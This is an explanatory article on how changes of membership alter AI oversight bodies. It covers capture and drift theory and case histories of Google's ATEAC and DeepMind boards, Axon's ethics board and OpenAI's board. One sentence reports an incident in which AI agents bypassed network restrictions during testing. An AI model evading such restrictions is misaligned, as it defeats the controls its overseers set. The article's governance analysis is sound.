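# How changes of membership alter AI oversight bodies

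## What AI oversight bodies are and how new members can change their work

An AI oversight body is a board, trust, council or committee whose job is to review, advise on or block what an organisation does with artificial intelligence. Companies, governments and the United Nations have all created such bodies. Each consists of a small group of people, often between five and twenty, who work from a founding document such as a charter, a statute or terms of reference. The document may stay the same for years while the people come and go. Membership drift is a gradual or sudden change in who holds the seats, and so in the expertise, interests and loyalties present. (Employees who test models for safety inside a company do a different job, and the term "oversight body" leaves them out.)

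### Four kinds of body

A company's board of directors is the oversight body closest to its decisions. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and it delegates some tasks to committees of its members. The most familiar is the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts and auditors. Some AI developers, including OpenAI, have added a safety committee.

A board can have formal power to block a decision. OpenAI's safety policy allows the board to reverse management's decisions and order another course, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve AI developers. Few of the other developers gave their boards that much power. Only three of the twelve had board-level risk oversight, nine scored 10% or less on that criterion, and in most of the companies the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead.

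Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that elects directors of the company. Such bodies were rare. Ten of the other eleven developers scored zero on the criterion of having a further oversight body beyond the board. Electing directors is a strong power but a slow one, because a trust that dislikes a product has to act through the directors it has elected.

An advisory ethics council, such as the one Google announced in 2019 and cancelled about a week later, can only give opinions, which the company may ignore. If it does, members can publish their objections or resign, hoping that the embarrassment will persuade the company to follow their advice.

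Governments also set up boards, alone or jointly. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first brief in September 2026, on an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents had bypassed network restrictions during testing. The panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable systems. It can issue warnings but not orders, while other government boards can block actions if a statute gives them the power. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that bank supervision began as an agreement among the banks and that law made it binding only later.

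Their paper distinguishes blocking from advising more sharply than most. They define control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to make a difference, and who are held accountable if they fail to. Auditing, warning and recommending do not meet this definition. At most AI laboratories, they write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

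### The mandate on paper and the mandate in practice

A body's stated mandate is the work assigned to it in its charter, statute or terms of reference. Its working mandate is what it actually reviews, recommends and blocks. The two can diverge without any change to the text. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop things "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested it.

An invented example shows how membership alone can create the gap. Suppose a company sells software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and a five-member committee reviews each new version. Under the charter, any three members can hold a version back. The strictest member would let the software miss at most 1 in 100 seriously ill patients, and the others would allow 2, 3, 4 and 8. A new version misses 5 in 100, so four members object and the version is held back.

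Then the two strictest members leave. Their successors, who are competent and honest, would accept 6 and 7. When the company submits the same version again, only two members object, one too few to block it. The software goes on sale, although the charter has not changed.

When three votes out of five are needed, the middle member decides the result, and the middle position has moved from 3 to 6. If the two most lenient members had left instead and been replaced by even more lenient people, the middle position would have stayed at 3 and the version would still be on hold. The number of new members is therefore a poor measure of how much a body has changed.

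New members can also change which questions a body asks, and voting records don't show this. Suppose one of the departed members was a statistician who always asked for the error rate among patients over eighty. The next version misses 2 in 100 patients overall but 12 in 100 of those over eighty. Nobody asks for the breakdown, so the two remaining sceptics see only the overall figure, which is within their limits, and the minutes record a unanimous approval.

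### How a seat changes hands

The most orderly way for membership to change is for a member's term to end and someone else to take the seat. If all five terms in the example ended together, whoever fills the seats could replace the whole committee in a day. Staggered terms end in different years, so only part of a body can change at once. With one seat falling vacant each year, replacing a majority of this committee would take at least two years, and people would have time to notice.

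It also matters who picks the successor. In a self-perpetuating body, the sitting members choose, which keeps the company out of appointments but lets members keep selecting people like themselves. On company boards, the concern is instead that co-opted directors, those who joined after the current chief executive took office, may feel indebted to that chief executive.

Members also resign in protest. Resigning may be the strongest action available to someone on an advisory council, but a member can do it only once, and those who do are usually the ones who objected most. If the two strictest members of the invented committee resign, only two of the remaining three object to the software. The charter requires three objections to block it, so the product can be released before anyone has named a successor.

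A member may also leave over a conflict of interest, such as owning shares in the company or advising a competitor, so that the body keeps its credibility. But people who understand AI well enough to judge it often have such ties, so a strict rule can deprive a body of the expertise it most needs. Under a softer rule, the member stays but sits out decisions that the conflict affects.

Dismissal is the most direct method. Many charters allow it only for cause, meaning for stated reasons such as misconduct. Without such a rule, whoever holds the power to dismiss can remove a member over a vote, and the remaining members will know that they could be dismissed for the same reason.

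An appointing authority can also change a body by leaving seats empty. A quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a body to act. If the quorum is four and two of the five seats stay empty, the committee cannot act. The effect depends on the committee's charter. If a product needs the committee's approval, it cannot go ahead, but if products go ahead unless the committee objects, the authority can prevent objections by delaying appointments.

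Enlarging a body can also change its decisions, even though every sitting member keeps a seat. If four lenient members join the original five and decisions require a majority of the nine, the four members who objected become a minority. Enlargement could equally bring in a nurse and a geriatrician whom the founders overlooked.

Last, a member may leave to work for the organisation under oversight, which then gains someone who knows how the remaining members think. The prospect of such a job may affect the body even before anyone leaves, since a member who hopes for one has a reason to be agreeable. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for AI regulation, describes the incentive: companies may find ways to reward overseers for approving their systems, and if being first to market is worth enough, those rewards may outweigh anything a government can offer.

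### Capture

An oversight body is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The idea comes from the study of government regulators, and some definitions are very broad. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), counts any process through which special interests affect what the state does. The article argues that AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more than the regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they don't understand AI look for experts and find that the dominant companies employ them.

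*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not involve corruption such as bribery. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes a cultural kind of capture, in which an industry's ideas and values come to dominate. One way this can happen is through personnel. *Both eyes open* notes that the people qualified to work for a regulator often have the qualifications and contacts to work in the industry. As a remedy, it proposes many private regulators with overlapping duties, reasoning that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them. This argument rests on incentives, and the paper does not present it as a solution; it calls for formal tests to detect collusion in real AI markets.

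Capture and membership drift overlap, but either can occur without the other. Members who never leave may come to share the company's view over years of friendly meetings, and new members may be tougher on the company than the old ones.

### Political drift

Political scientists have long studied the related problem of how lawmakers can hold a government agency to the purpose they created it for. In work from 1989 onwards, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle separated two dangers. The first, bureaucratic drift, is that the agency strays from the law and makes different policy from what the lawmakers wanted. The second is that the lawmakers lose office and their successors want something else. MacDonald and McGrath (2019) call this coalitional drift in *A Race for the Regs*. They observe that the new majority can use its supervision of the agency and control of the budget to have the old law applied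 in a new way without repealing it.

Lawmakers therefore have to protect themselves against the agency and protect the agency against later lawmakers. This is how the *Series editors' preface* (1995) to Horn's book on public administration sums up his problem. The two protections conflict. Any control that today's majority keeps over the agency passes to the next majority, so today's lawmakers can deny that control to their successors only by giving it up themselves.

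Deadlines are one partial solution. MacDonald and McGrath studied American laws from 1995 to 2014 and found that Congress was more likely to set agencies deadlines for writing rules when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finished their rules faster in such periods, and faster still under a deadline. The majority was settling its policy while it could still supervise the result. Another partial solution is to insulate agencies from political control. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of this research, cites a finding that American state legislators made more use of insulated boards when their political future was less certain.

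This applies fairly directly to a company. The founders who write the charter correspond to the lawmakers, the oversight body to the agency, and later executives and investors to the next majority. Rules that make members easy to remove protect against a body that ignores its charter, but they also let later management get rid of a body that follows it.

Gersen also describes the "ally principle," which holds that lawmakers will want to give an agency more freedom the closer its views are to their own. Founders of an oversight body who appoint people they trust have the same reason to write a loose charter, and the charter stays loose after those people leave.

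Gersen reports research from the early 1990s in which American agencies appeared to shift their output after changes in personnel. This suggests that new people can change what an agency does, but a president who replaces an agency's head usually wants other things to change too, so it is hard to credit the new person with the whole effect.

### Institutional drift

A third body of theory concerns institutions whose rules stay in place while their effect changes. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, describe two ways this happens. In drift, people keep a rule the same while circumstances change. Their example is the American federal minimum wage, which is not linked to inflation and so loses value as prices rise. Anyone who wants it lower need only prevent an update. In conversion, people use a rule for a purpose its makers did not have in mind. Congress passed the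 Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", and corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was a restraint of trade.

New members who reinterpret an old charter are doing something close to conversion. Drift, as Hacker and colleagues use the term, requires no new members. For example, a company may have filled a committee in 2019 with five experts on facial recognition who now review software agents that none of them understands, under the same charter. The committee's mandate has shrunk in practice because its membership has not changed.

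Either process can be slow, and slow change is easy to overlook. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen (2010) argue that scholars were wrong to treat slow change as less important than sudden upheaval, because small steps can add up to very large consequences.

### The case for turnover

The simplest reason to replace members of a stale committee is that new ones can bring expertise the old ones lack. Turnover also breaks up cosy relations between members and those they oversee. If capture can work through familiarity and a shared outlook, as the cultural account holds, then long service is itself a risk, and term limits can address it without proof of wrongdoing. Turnover also allows poor initial appointments to be corrected, which matters because companies usually choose the first members themselves, sometimes in a hurry.

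In some of the models that Gersen surveys, officials who disagree with the politicians above them have more reason to put in the work of becoming experts. By analogy, a newcomer who doubts a committee's prevailing view may work harder to learn the subject than a member who shares it. However, these models describe idealised officials, and a real newcomer also starts out knowing less about the company than the person who left.

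Membership drift can therefore be good or bad. The invented committee became more permissive, which would have been an improvement if its strictest members had been holding back software that missed 5 patients in 100 when the nurses it would assist were missing 10. In that case, the old majority's strictness would have been causing deaths.

The number of products a body blocks cannot settle such a question, because a body may block fewer products when the products improve. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. If that number falls soon after two members are replaced, the cause could be better software or easier questions, and it is worth finding out which.

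## Google's outside advisory council, cancelled in 2019 over its membership

Google cancelled its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in April 2019, nine days after announcing it, amid a quarrel over who should sit on it. The council never met and made no decisions.

### From announcement to cancellation

An earlier staff protest helped to prompt the council, according to Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*. In 2018 Google employees objected to the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles.

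Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the council on 26 March 2019. His blog post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), named eight members: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, the drone company head Dyan Gibbens, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. They would serve during 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions.

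Walker told a conference in San Francisco that the council would review Google's projects and write reports on whether any broke the AI principles, but that it could not veto a project, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). The council would have no set agenda. Possible subjects included military work and authoritarian states' use of AI, according to Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

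Bryson (2019) wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that Google planned for members to spend the first meeting, a full day, looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition. That day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from each member, so the total commitment was four days at most.

Some AI experts objected to Gibbens and James as soon as Walker read out the names. Gibbens's company, Trumbull, developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had protested against Maven a year before. She might have known more than anyone else on the council about military drones, but she also had a business interest in the subject.

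Acquisti withdrew on 30 March. He wrote on Twitter that he did not think the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness and inclusion in AI, and would not explain further.

On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. They cited her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, and described her as anti-trans and anti-immigrant. By that evening 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The number of Google signatories later reached 2,476, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019). Gibbens faced a petition too. In *Google's brand-new AI ethics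 board is already falling apart*, Currier (2019) quotes a Vox article pointing out that Gibbens and James were two of the council's three women.

Bryson, the third, stayed. She told the Press Herald that she was a liberal but thought political diversity on the panel made sense, and that she did not believe Google had set it up for show. She also thought Google had good reason to want the advice, because it worried about liability if it released harmful products. Her most quoted defence of serving alongside James was less helpful, because it cast doubt on the other six members. "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people," she said, in a remark that ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* repeated.

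On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's post. The council could not "function as we wanted" in the current environment, so the company was ending it and would look for other ways to get outside opinions. The employees had asked Google to remove one person, and it dropped everyone. Walker's announcement had contained no procedure for removing or replacing a member, which left Google to improvise one under pressure or give up. (Axon's ethics board came apart differently in 2022, when members resigned.)

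### Why nobody outside Google could defend the list

Google had published the members' names and achievements but not its reasons for choosing them. Several experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* thought this omission was a large part of the problem. Irina Raicu, who directed an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, wondered who at Google had decided on the invitations, and thought the argument might have gone differently if the company had explained its criteria. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that without published criteria and duties the public cannot tell a useful board from a rubber stamp.

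According to a passage of the employees' letter that Boing Boing (2019) reproduced, the person who took credit for appointing James partly explained the choice by saying she was there for "diversity of thought". The employees thought this made matters worse because it treated her opinions about trans people as one more useful perspective.

Bryson gave a fuller explanation. She questioned people at Google to find out whether losing the council mattered, and they told her they had looked for people who knew things Google didn't, differed from each other in many ways, and would be blunt. The members also had to be willing to listen and change their minds. Nobody was there to represent a particular group.

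These are sensible criteria for finding the holes in a draft policy. They are less help in answering the petition, because they leave open whether any view or past conduct would rule a candidate out. They also don't require training in ethics. Bryson thought that was right, because ATEAC was an advisory council and not an ethics board. Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, compared the council to one on AI law with only one lawyer. Google caused the confusion, because Walker's post introduced the council as a complement to the AI principles, which he called "an ethical charter", so people reasonably expected ethicists.

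Even the members were poorly placed to defend each other, because they had accepted without knowing who else would serve. When an email finally named the others, Bryson was too busy to look them up. Once the row began, she spoke to each member she didn't already know, or to somebody in that person's field. She came away thinking that Google had assembled exactly the council it wanted, but by then she was inferring the company's reasoning from outside.

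### Unfit members or necessary political range

The critics based their case on who gets hurt when AI fails. Some systems misidentified transgender people, and others showed racial bias. One of the employees behind the letter told MIT Technology Review that the people most exposed to such failures were also the ones the Heritage Foundation's policies would harm. These critics considered James unfit because she would be judging risks to people whose claims she rejected. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, wanted any such group to work from international human rights law and exclude people with a record of discrimination.

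In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), James wrote that it was odd to call her a bigot, since she was a black woman who had grown up fighting segregation and had been among the children who integrated a white school in Richmond in 1961. Her main argument was that Google needed to hear from conservatives, because it has enormous control over the information Americans see and conservatives suspected it of suppressing their views. She argued that the other members could have questioned her about the apparent conflict between her policies and her acceptance of every person, and that both sides would have learned something.

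MIT Technology Review raised a more cynical possibility, that Google had appointed James and Gibbens to placate critics on the right. Its evidence was thin, mostly that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had met President Trump at about the time of the announcement. But James asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against anti-business policies from the left, which suggests she thought her seat had some political value for the company.

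No selection procedure could have satisfied both sides about James. The employees thought her views on trans people and immigrants had no place on the council, while she thought it needed such views. A different conservative might have met less opposition. The anonymous employee complained that James was more than a conservative voice, so many of the signatories might have accepted an expert on online speech who had never campaigned on trans rights. I doubt this would have satisfied James, who wanted a discussion of how religious values conflict with other values. A conservative acceptable to the petitioners would probably have avoided that discussion.

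Choosing members by lottery, as juries are chosen, would have dealt with one complaint. The employees argued that Google endorsed James's views by appointing her, and selecting someone at random doesn't endorse their views. But a random panel of eight has about a 90% chance of including someone with a view held by one person in four, and about a 92% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 1% of the population. A lottery would therefore have produced the range of political views James wanted, but usually not the representatives of vulnerable communities whom the employees wanted at the centre of decisions. Reserving seats for those communities would fix that, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify, which would renew the dispute over membership.

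ATEAC's lack of power over Google's products made the dispute over James harder to settle. A seat mainly conferred standing, which the employees did not want her to have. On a body with binding votes, she would have had one vote in eight, and her opponents could have relied on outvoting her.

Published membership criteria would have helped even without agreement on James. Google would have heard the objections while it could still change the list, and anyone defending the final choice could have cited the criteria.

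### DeepMind's unnamed ethics board

Google had kept the membership of an earlier board secret. When it bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor who did not know the details of the negotiations, told The Guardian that Google's bid was not the best financially, as far as he knew, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of this promise.

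Three years later DeepMind still would not name the members or describe what they discussed. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and then chief executive, said in January 2016 that the board had met, that it was internal and confidential, and that its purpose so far was mostly to educate its members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a board concerned with long-term risks should put quality before speed. Another co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, seems to have been less comfortable. Nature World News (2016) reported that when he was asked what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, he replied that he had put the same question to Google's co-founder Larry Page.

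It is unclear what became of the board. If any member had a conflict of interest, such as a stake in a rival laboratory, outsiders could not object because they didn't know who the members were. Secrecy spared Google a public dispute over the membership, but it also meant that the whole membership could have changed, or the board could have stopped meeting, without outsiders noticing.

DeepMind ran a second board differently. It reviewed the company's health projects, including its work with British hospitals, and first met in June 2016. DeepMind published the members' names, among them Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Suleyman promised they would be unpaid and free to speak publicly. Google reportedly disbanded this board too in April 2019, the same month it cancelled ATEAC, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health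 AI*.

### Who reviewed Google's AI afterwards

After ATEAC, Google relied on its own employees to check projects against the AI principles. The main internal reviewer was the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), in the global affairs division that Walker ran when he announced the council. In January 2024 the team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and Google moved 90% of its staff to a trust and safety group, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The remaining 10% stayed in RESIN. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

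On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles. It deleted a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had covered weapons, and a promise not to use AI for certain kinds of surveillance. When Bloomberg asked about the change, a spokesperson sent a link to a company blog post, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025).

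There is no public sign that Google consulted an outside body first, though it may have taken advice privately. Its progress report on responsible AI that year mentioned input from independent experts, but as part of evaluating risks, not deciding whether to drop the ban on weapons. Two weeks after the rewrite, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) wrote to Pichai asking for the company's reasons, particularly for removing the limits on weapons and surveillance.

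ATEAC would have been an obvious group to consult about the rewrite, since military work was among its intended subjects. The council could not have stopped the change, though its members could have objected publicly. However, Google had appointed them only for 2019, so the council might not have lasted until 2025 even without the petition.

Google reorganised its internal reviewers again in 2026. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to a chairman's role in August. News emerged later that month that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs. The change would bring the team closer to the company's lobbyists, and some staff feared it would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's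 *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

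## Axon's AI ethics board, the resignations of 2022 and the body that followed

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. It set up an AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in April 2018. The board worked for four years and changed some of the company's decisions, unlike Google's 2019 council, which never met. In June 2022 nine of its members resigned over a plan for drones armed with Tasers, and by September Axon had replaced the board with a new council.

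### What Axon promised the board

The board advised Axon but could not approve or veto products. In return, Axon made six promises, which the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) reprinted as "operating principles". Most of them were about information, such as how Axon's algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. Axon also promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns.

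Members signed confidentiality agreements covering products in development. They could talk freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but had to keep quiet about any that Axon dropped before then. The public might therefore never hear of a product that the board had persuaded Axon to drop.

Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Some members declined the money or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University, to run the board's business. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

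Axon chose the first members after consulting some of them. It had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, some because of the confidentiality agreements. A coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP warned the new board that its work would have no legitimacy unless it centred people from the most heavily policed communities. The first members suggested later ones, who joined with the sitting board's approval. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers, a former Seattle police chief and a community organiser.

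Some members worried that the board was becoming self-perpetuating and discussed a more orderly way of nominating people. But none of the six operating principles covered filling seats or keeping the board in existence.

### The advice against face recognition

The board concluded in its first report, in June 2019, that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. A supplier's claim of 99% accuracy meant little, the board wrote, without details of the lighting, the distance and whether the camera was moving. The technology also made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. The board said Axon should not deploy it until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across such groups, and left open whether deployment would be justified even then.

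The board set two further conditions concerning the police. It wanted evidence that a face recognition product would solve a real problem, and an open, democratic process before any jurisdiction adopted one. It tested its thinking on three hypothetical uses, including using a camera to find people on a "most wanted" list. Finding violent offenders would be a clear benefit, but most open warrants in the United States were for minor offences, and the warrant databases had large racial disparities.

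Axon accepted the advice the day the report came out. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", in a statement quoted by Complex. The board had asked Axon to commit to not developing such products, but Smith agreed only not to sell them for the time being, and Axon continued its research in the laboratory.

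The board published a second report in October 2019, on automated licence plate readers, and a review of its work in 2020. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected, though it rejected the board's advice on other occasions.

### June 2022

Axon told the board in 2021 about Project ION, a Taser for drones and robots. The idea then was that police might use a drone to disarm someone they would otherwise have shot. In May 2022, after more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial. The majority doubted that police forces would enforce rules on the drones or punish officers who broke them, according to the Policing Project (2023). They also doubted that Axon could vet the operators. The board knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so it worked out safeguards, including a ban on autonomous weapons, and started on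 a public report.

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It would station them in schools and other public places, where live camera feeds would help a remote operator stun a gunman within 60 seconds. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers.

The board had never considered such a use. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting it (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Axon acknowledged in its press release, reprinted by UAS Vision, that most of the board had opposed the police version. The company had asked the board to "re-engage" in light of the shootings. The board replied publicly that the surveillance was entirely new to it and that the decision to announce the plan was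 "deeply regrettable".

By Sunday 5 June one member, Wael Abd-Almageed, had told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith then announced that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback". The nine gave their reasons the next day in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They had joined knowing that Axon could reject their advice, but it had now bypassed its commitment to consult them. They also objected to the plan itself. For years they had warned Axon against constant live surveillance, which they expected to harm communities of colour, and they saw no realistic chance that the drones would solve the problem of mass shootings.

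Smith called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions. He also conceded that passion for stopping mass shootings had "led us to move quickly", as Police Magazine reported.

Accounts of the board's size differ. *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a press release the Policing Project issued on the day of the resignations, gives 13 members, but the Policing Project's later accounts give 12. The resignation statement gives no total but records 12 votes on the trial, so 12 is the better figure unless a member missed the vote.

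Nine people resigned, but only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had not voted against it. That person may have accepted a police trial of an armed drone but objected to serving a company that announced a different one without asking the board.

### The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council

Axon established its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in the United States in September 2022 and added a British branch in October. Its members were community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics. This partly met the civil rights groups' demands of 2018, so the new members may have been better able than the old ones to judge how a product would affect heavily policed neighbourhoods.

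The council was closer to the company than the old board had been. Friedman, an outsider, had chaired the board, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice-president led the council. According to Axon's *Innovating for a more equitable future*, a company team "owns the relationship" with the council. The old board had approved its own new members after the first round, but it is unclear whether the council's members have any say in who joins them.

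The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. That limit alone is not much of a change, because the old board also found it could not study everything and concentrated on AI. But Axon had promised to bring the old board any product that raised ethical concerns, which made it awkward to withhold a controversial one. In September 2023 The Markup could find no operating principles for the council on Axon's website. The company would not answer directly when asked whether the council was advising on armed drones.

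The Markup found no public reports from the council either, and the old board's reports had disappeared from the site. Axon later released a year-end report on the council's work in 2023. The following year it replaced that report with a broader company report that also covered its community team.

Neither body could make Axon follow its advice. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the council, but he had made no such commitment to the old board. If Axon rejected its advice, the old board could publish its disagreement, as it was preparing to do in May 2022. It is uncertain whether the council could do the same if Axon objected.

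### Face recognition returns

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras with face recognition. The cameras looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and another 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant. About 50 officers would take part, in daylight only, until the end of the month. They would not learn of any matches during their shifts, because staff would analyse the results later at the station. These details come from *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald.

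Axon argues that the trial is justified because the technology has changed. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025), the chief executive describes it as significantly more accurate than in 2019 and calls the trial "early-stage field research", not a launch. Some of his promises resemble the old board's advice. He says the system discards faces that do not resemble anyone on the list, a person checks every match, and Axon has tuned the system to err towards missing a wanted person rather than picking out an innocent one. The board had worried that the technology would pick out innocent people when police were looking for suspects.

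Axon has a weaker case on equal performance. It told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people, which is hard to reconcile with the board's demand that the technology work equally well for everyone. Axon could answer that the demand applied to deployment and that a trial is how to find out whether the technology meets it. But the trial scanned real people's faces, and Axon declined to name the supplier of the face recognition model.

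Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was a great idea if it came with transparency and accountability, but that this one had neither. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and local legislators to deliberate before police used the technology. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement, so her office could not review it beforehand.

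The change of membership may not be the only reason for the reversal. Six years had passed, the algorithms had improved, and the old board had intended to revisit the question. It might have agreed to a trial by 2025, perhaps with stricter terms. Smith writes that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but does not say what those insights were or whether the council favoured the trial.

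The change in working mandate is easier to see in how the advice reached the public. In 2019 anyone could read the outsiders' reasoning and compare it with Axon's response, whereas in 2025 readers had only Smith's word, in a blog post, that the council had contributed.

### Was resigning worth it?

Axon had gone ahead despite the board's vote and Friedman's plea, and the board's public criticism had not stopped it. It paused once news of the resignations was out. The members who resigned cannot take all the credit, because there was also a public outcry, and a critic quoted by Gizmodo credited both. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose lawyer Jennifer Lynch was one of the nine, thanked people who had protested on social media and called the plan thwarted "for now".

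That caution was sensible. In January 2023 Friedman said Axon was still pushing armed drones, and in July the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon had shipped no Taser drones by that September, and a spokesman said interest was highest in uses that could save officers' lives. The resignations seem to have helped stop the plan for schools, but Axon did not abandon the broader idea.

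The resignations effectively ended the board. All eight opponents of the trial were probably among the nine members who left, in which case the remaining three had all voted for it. The Policing Project, which staffed the board, resigned too. The departing members could still criticise Axon, and in January 2023 they published their full reasoning in the Policing Project's *Axon's Project ION* (2023). But they had lost access to the company's plans. In 2019 the board had reported that Axon answered every request for information, but by 2025 Friedman was asking for the face recognition evaluations through a journalist.

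The members who resigned could have stayed a little longer. Friedman asked what the emergency was, given that Axon would have nothing ready for a couple of years. This was a good argument against Smith's haste, but it also meant the board had time to publish its report in the autumn and resign if Axon ignored it. By staying, though, the members would have lent their names to a company that had just broken its main promise to them. An autumn report would probably have attracted far less attention than nine resignations within two weeks of Uvalde.

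Resigning was reasonable because the board had no veto, but it let Axon decide what kind of body came next. A rule allowing the remaining members to fill the empty seats would have preserved the board, but it would probably have let the three people most comfortable with the drones choose their new colleagues. Letting those who resigned nominate their successors would have protected the board's willingness to object, though a company would need unusual patience to agree to it.

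## OpenAI's board and safety committee, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's board could dismiss the company's chief executive, whereas the outside advisers at Google and Axon could only give opinions. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Their successors created a safety committee, which can now stop the company from releasing an AI model.

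### Nine directors, then six

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs of its board. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Altman became chief executive. Investors put billions into the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's directors controlled it and chose their own successors.

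By March 2019 the board had eight members, three of whom, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. One of the other five was Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation, Open Philanthropy, had promised OpenAI $30 million. He left in 2021. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joined that year, and a few months later, in September, OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment of Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre that studies security and new technology.

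At the start of 2023 the board had nine directors. Toner, Hurd and the three employees held five of the seats. The other four directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. Hoffman stepped down in March to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. Zilis left the same month, and Hurd left by July to run for president. The remaining six reportedly could not agree on replacements, so the seats stayed empty.

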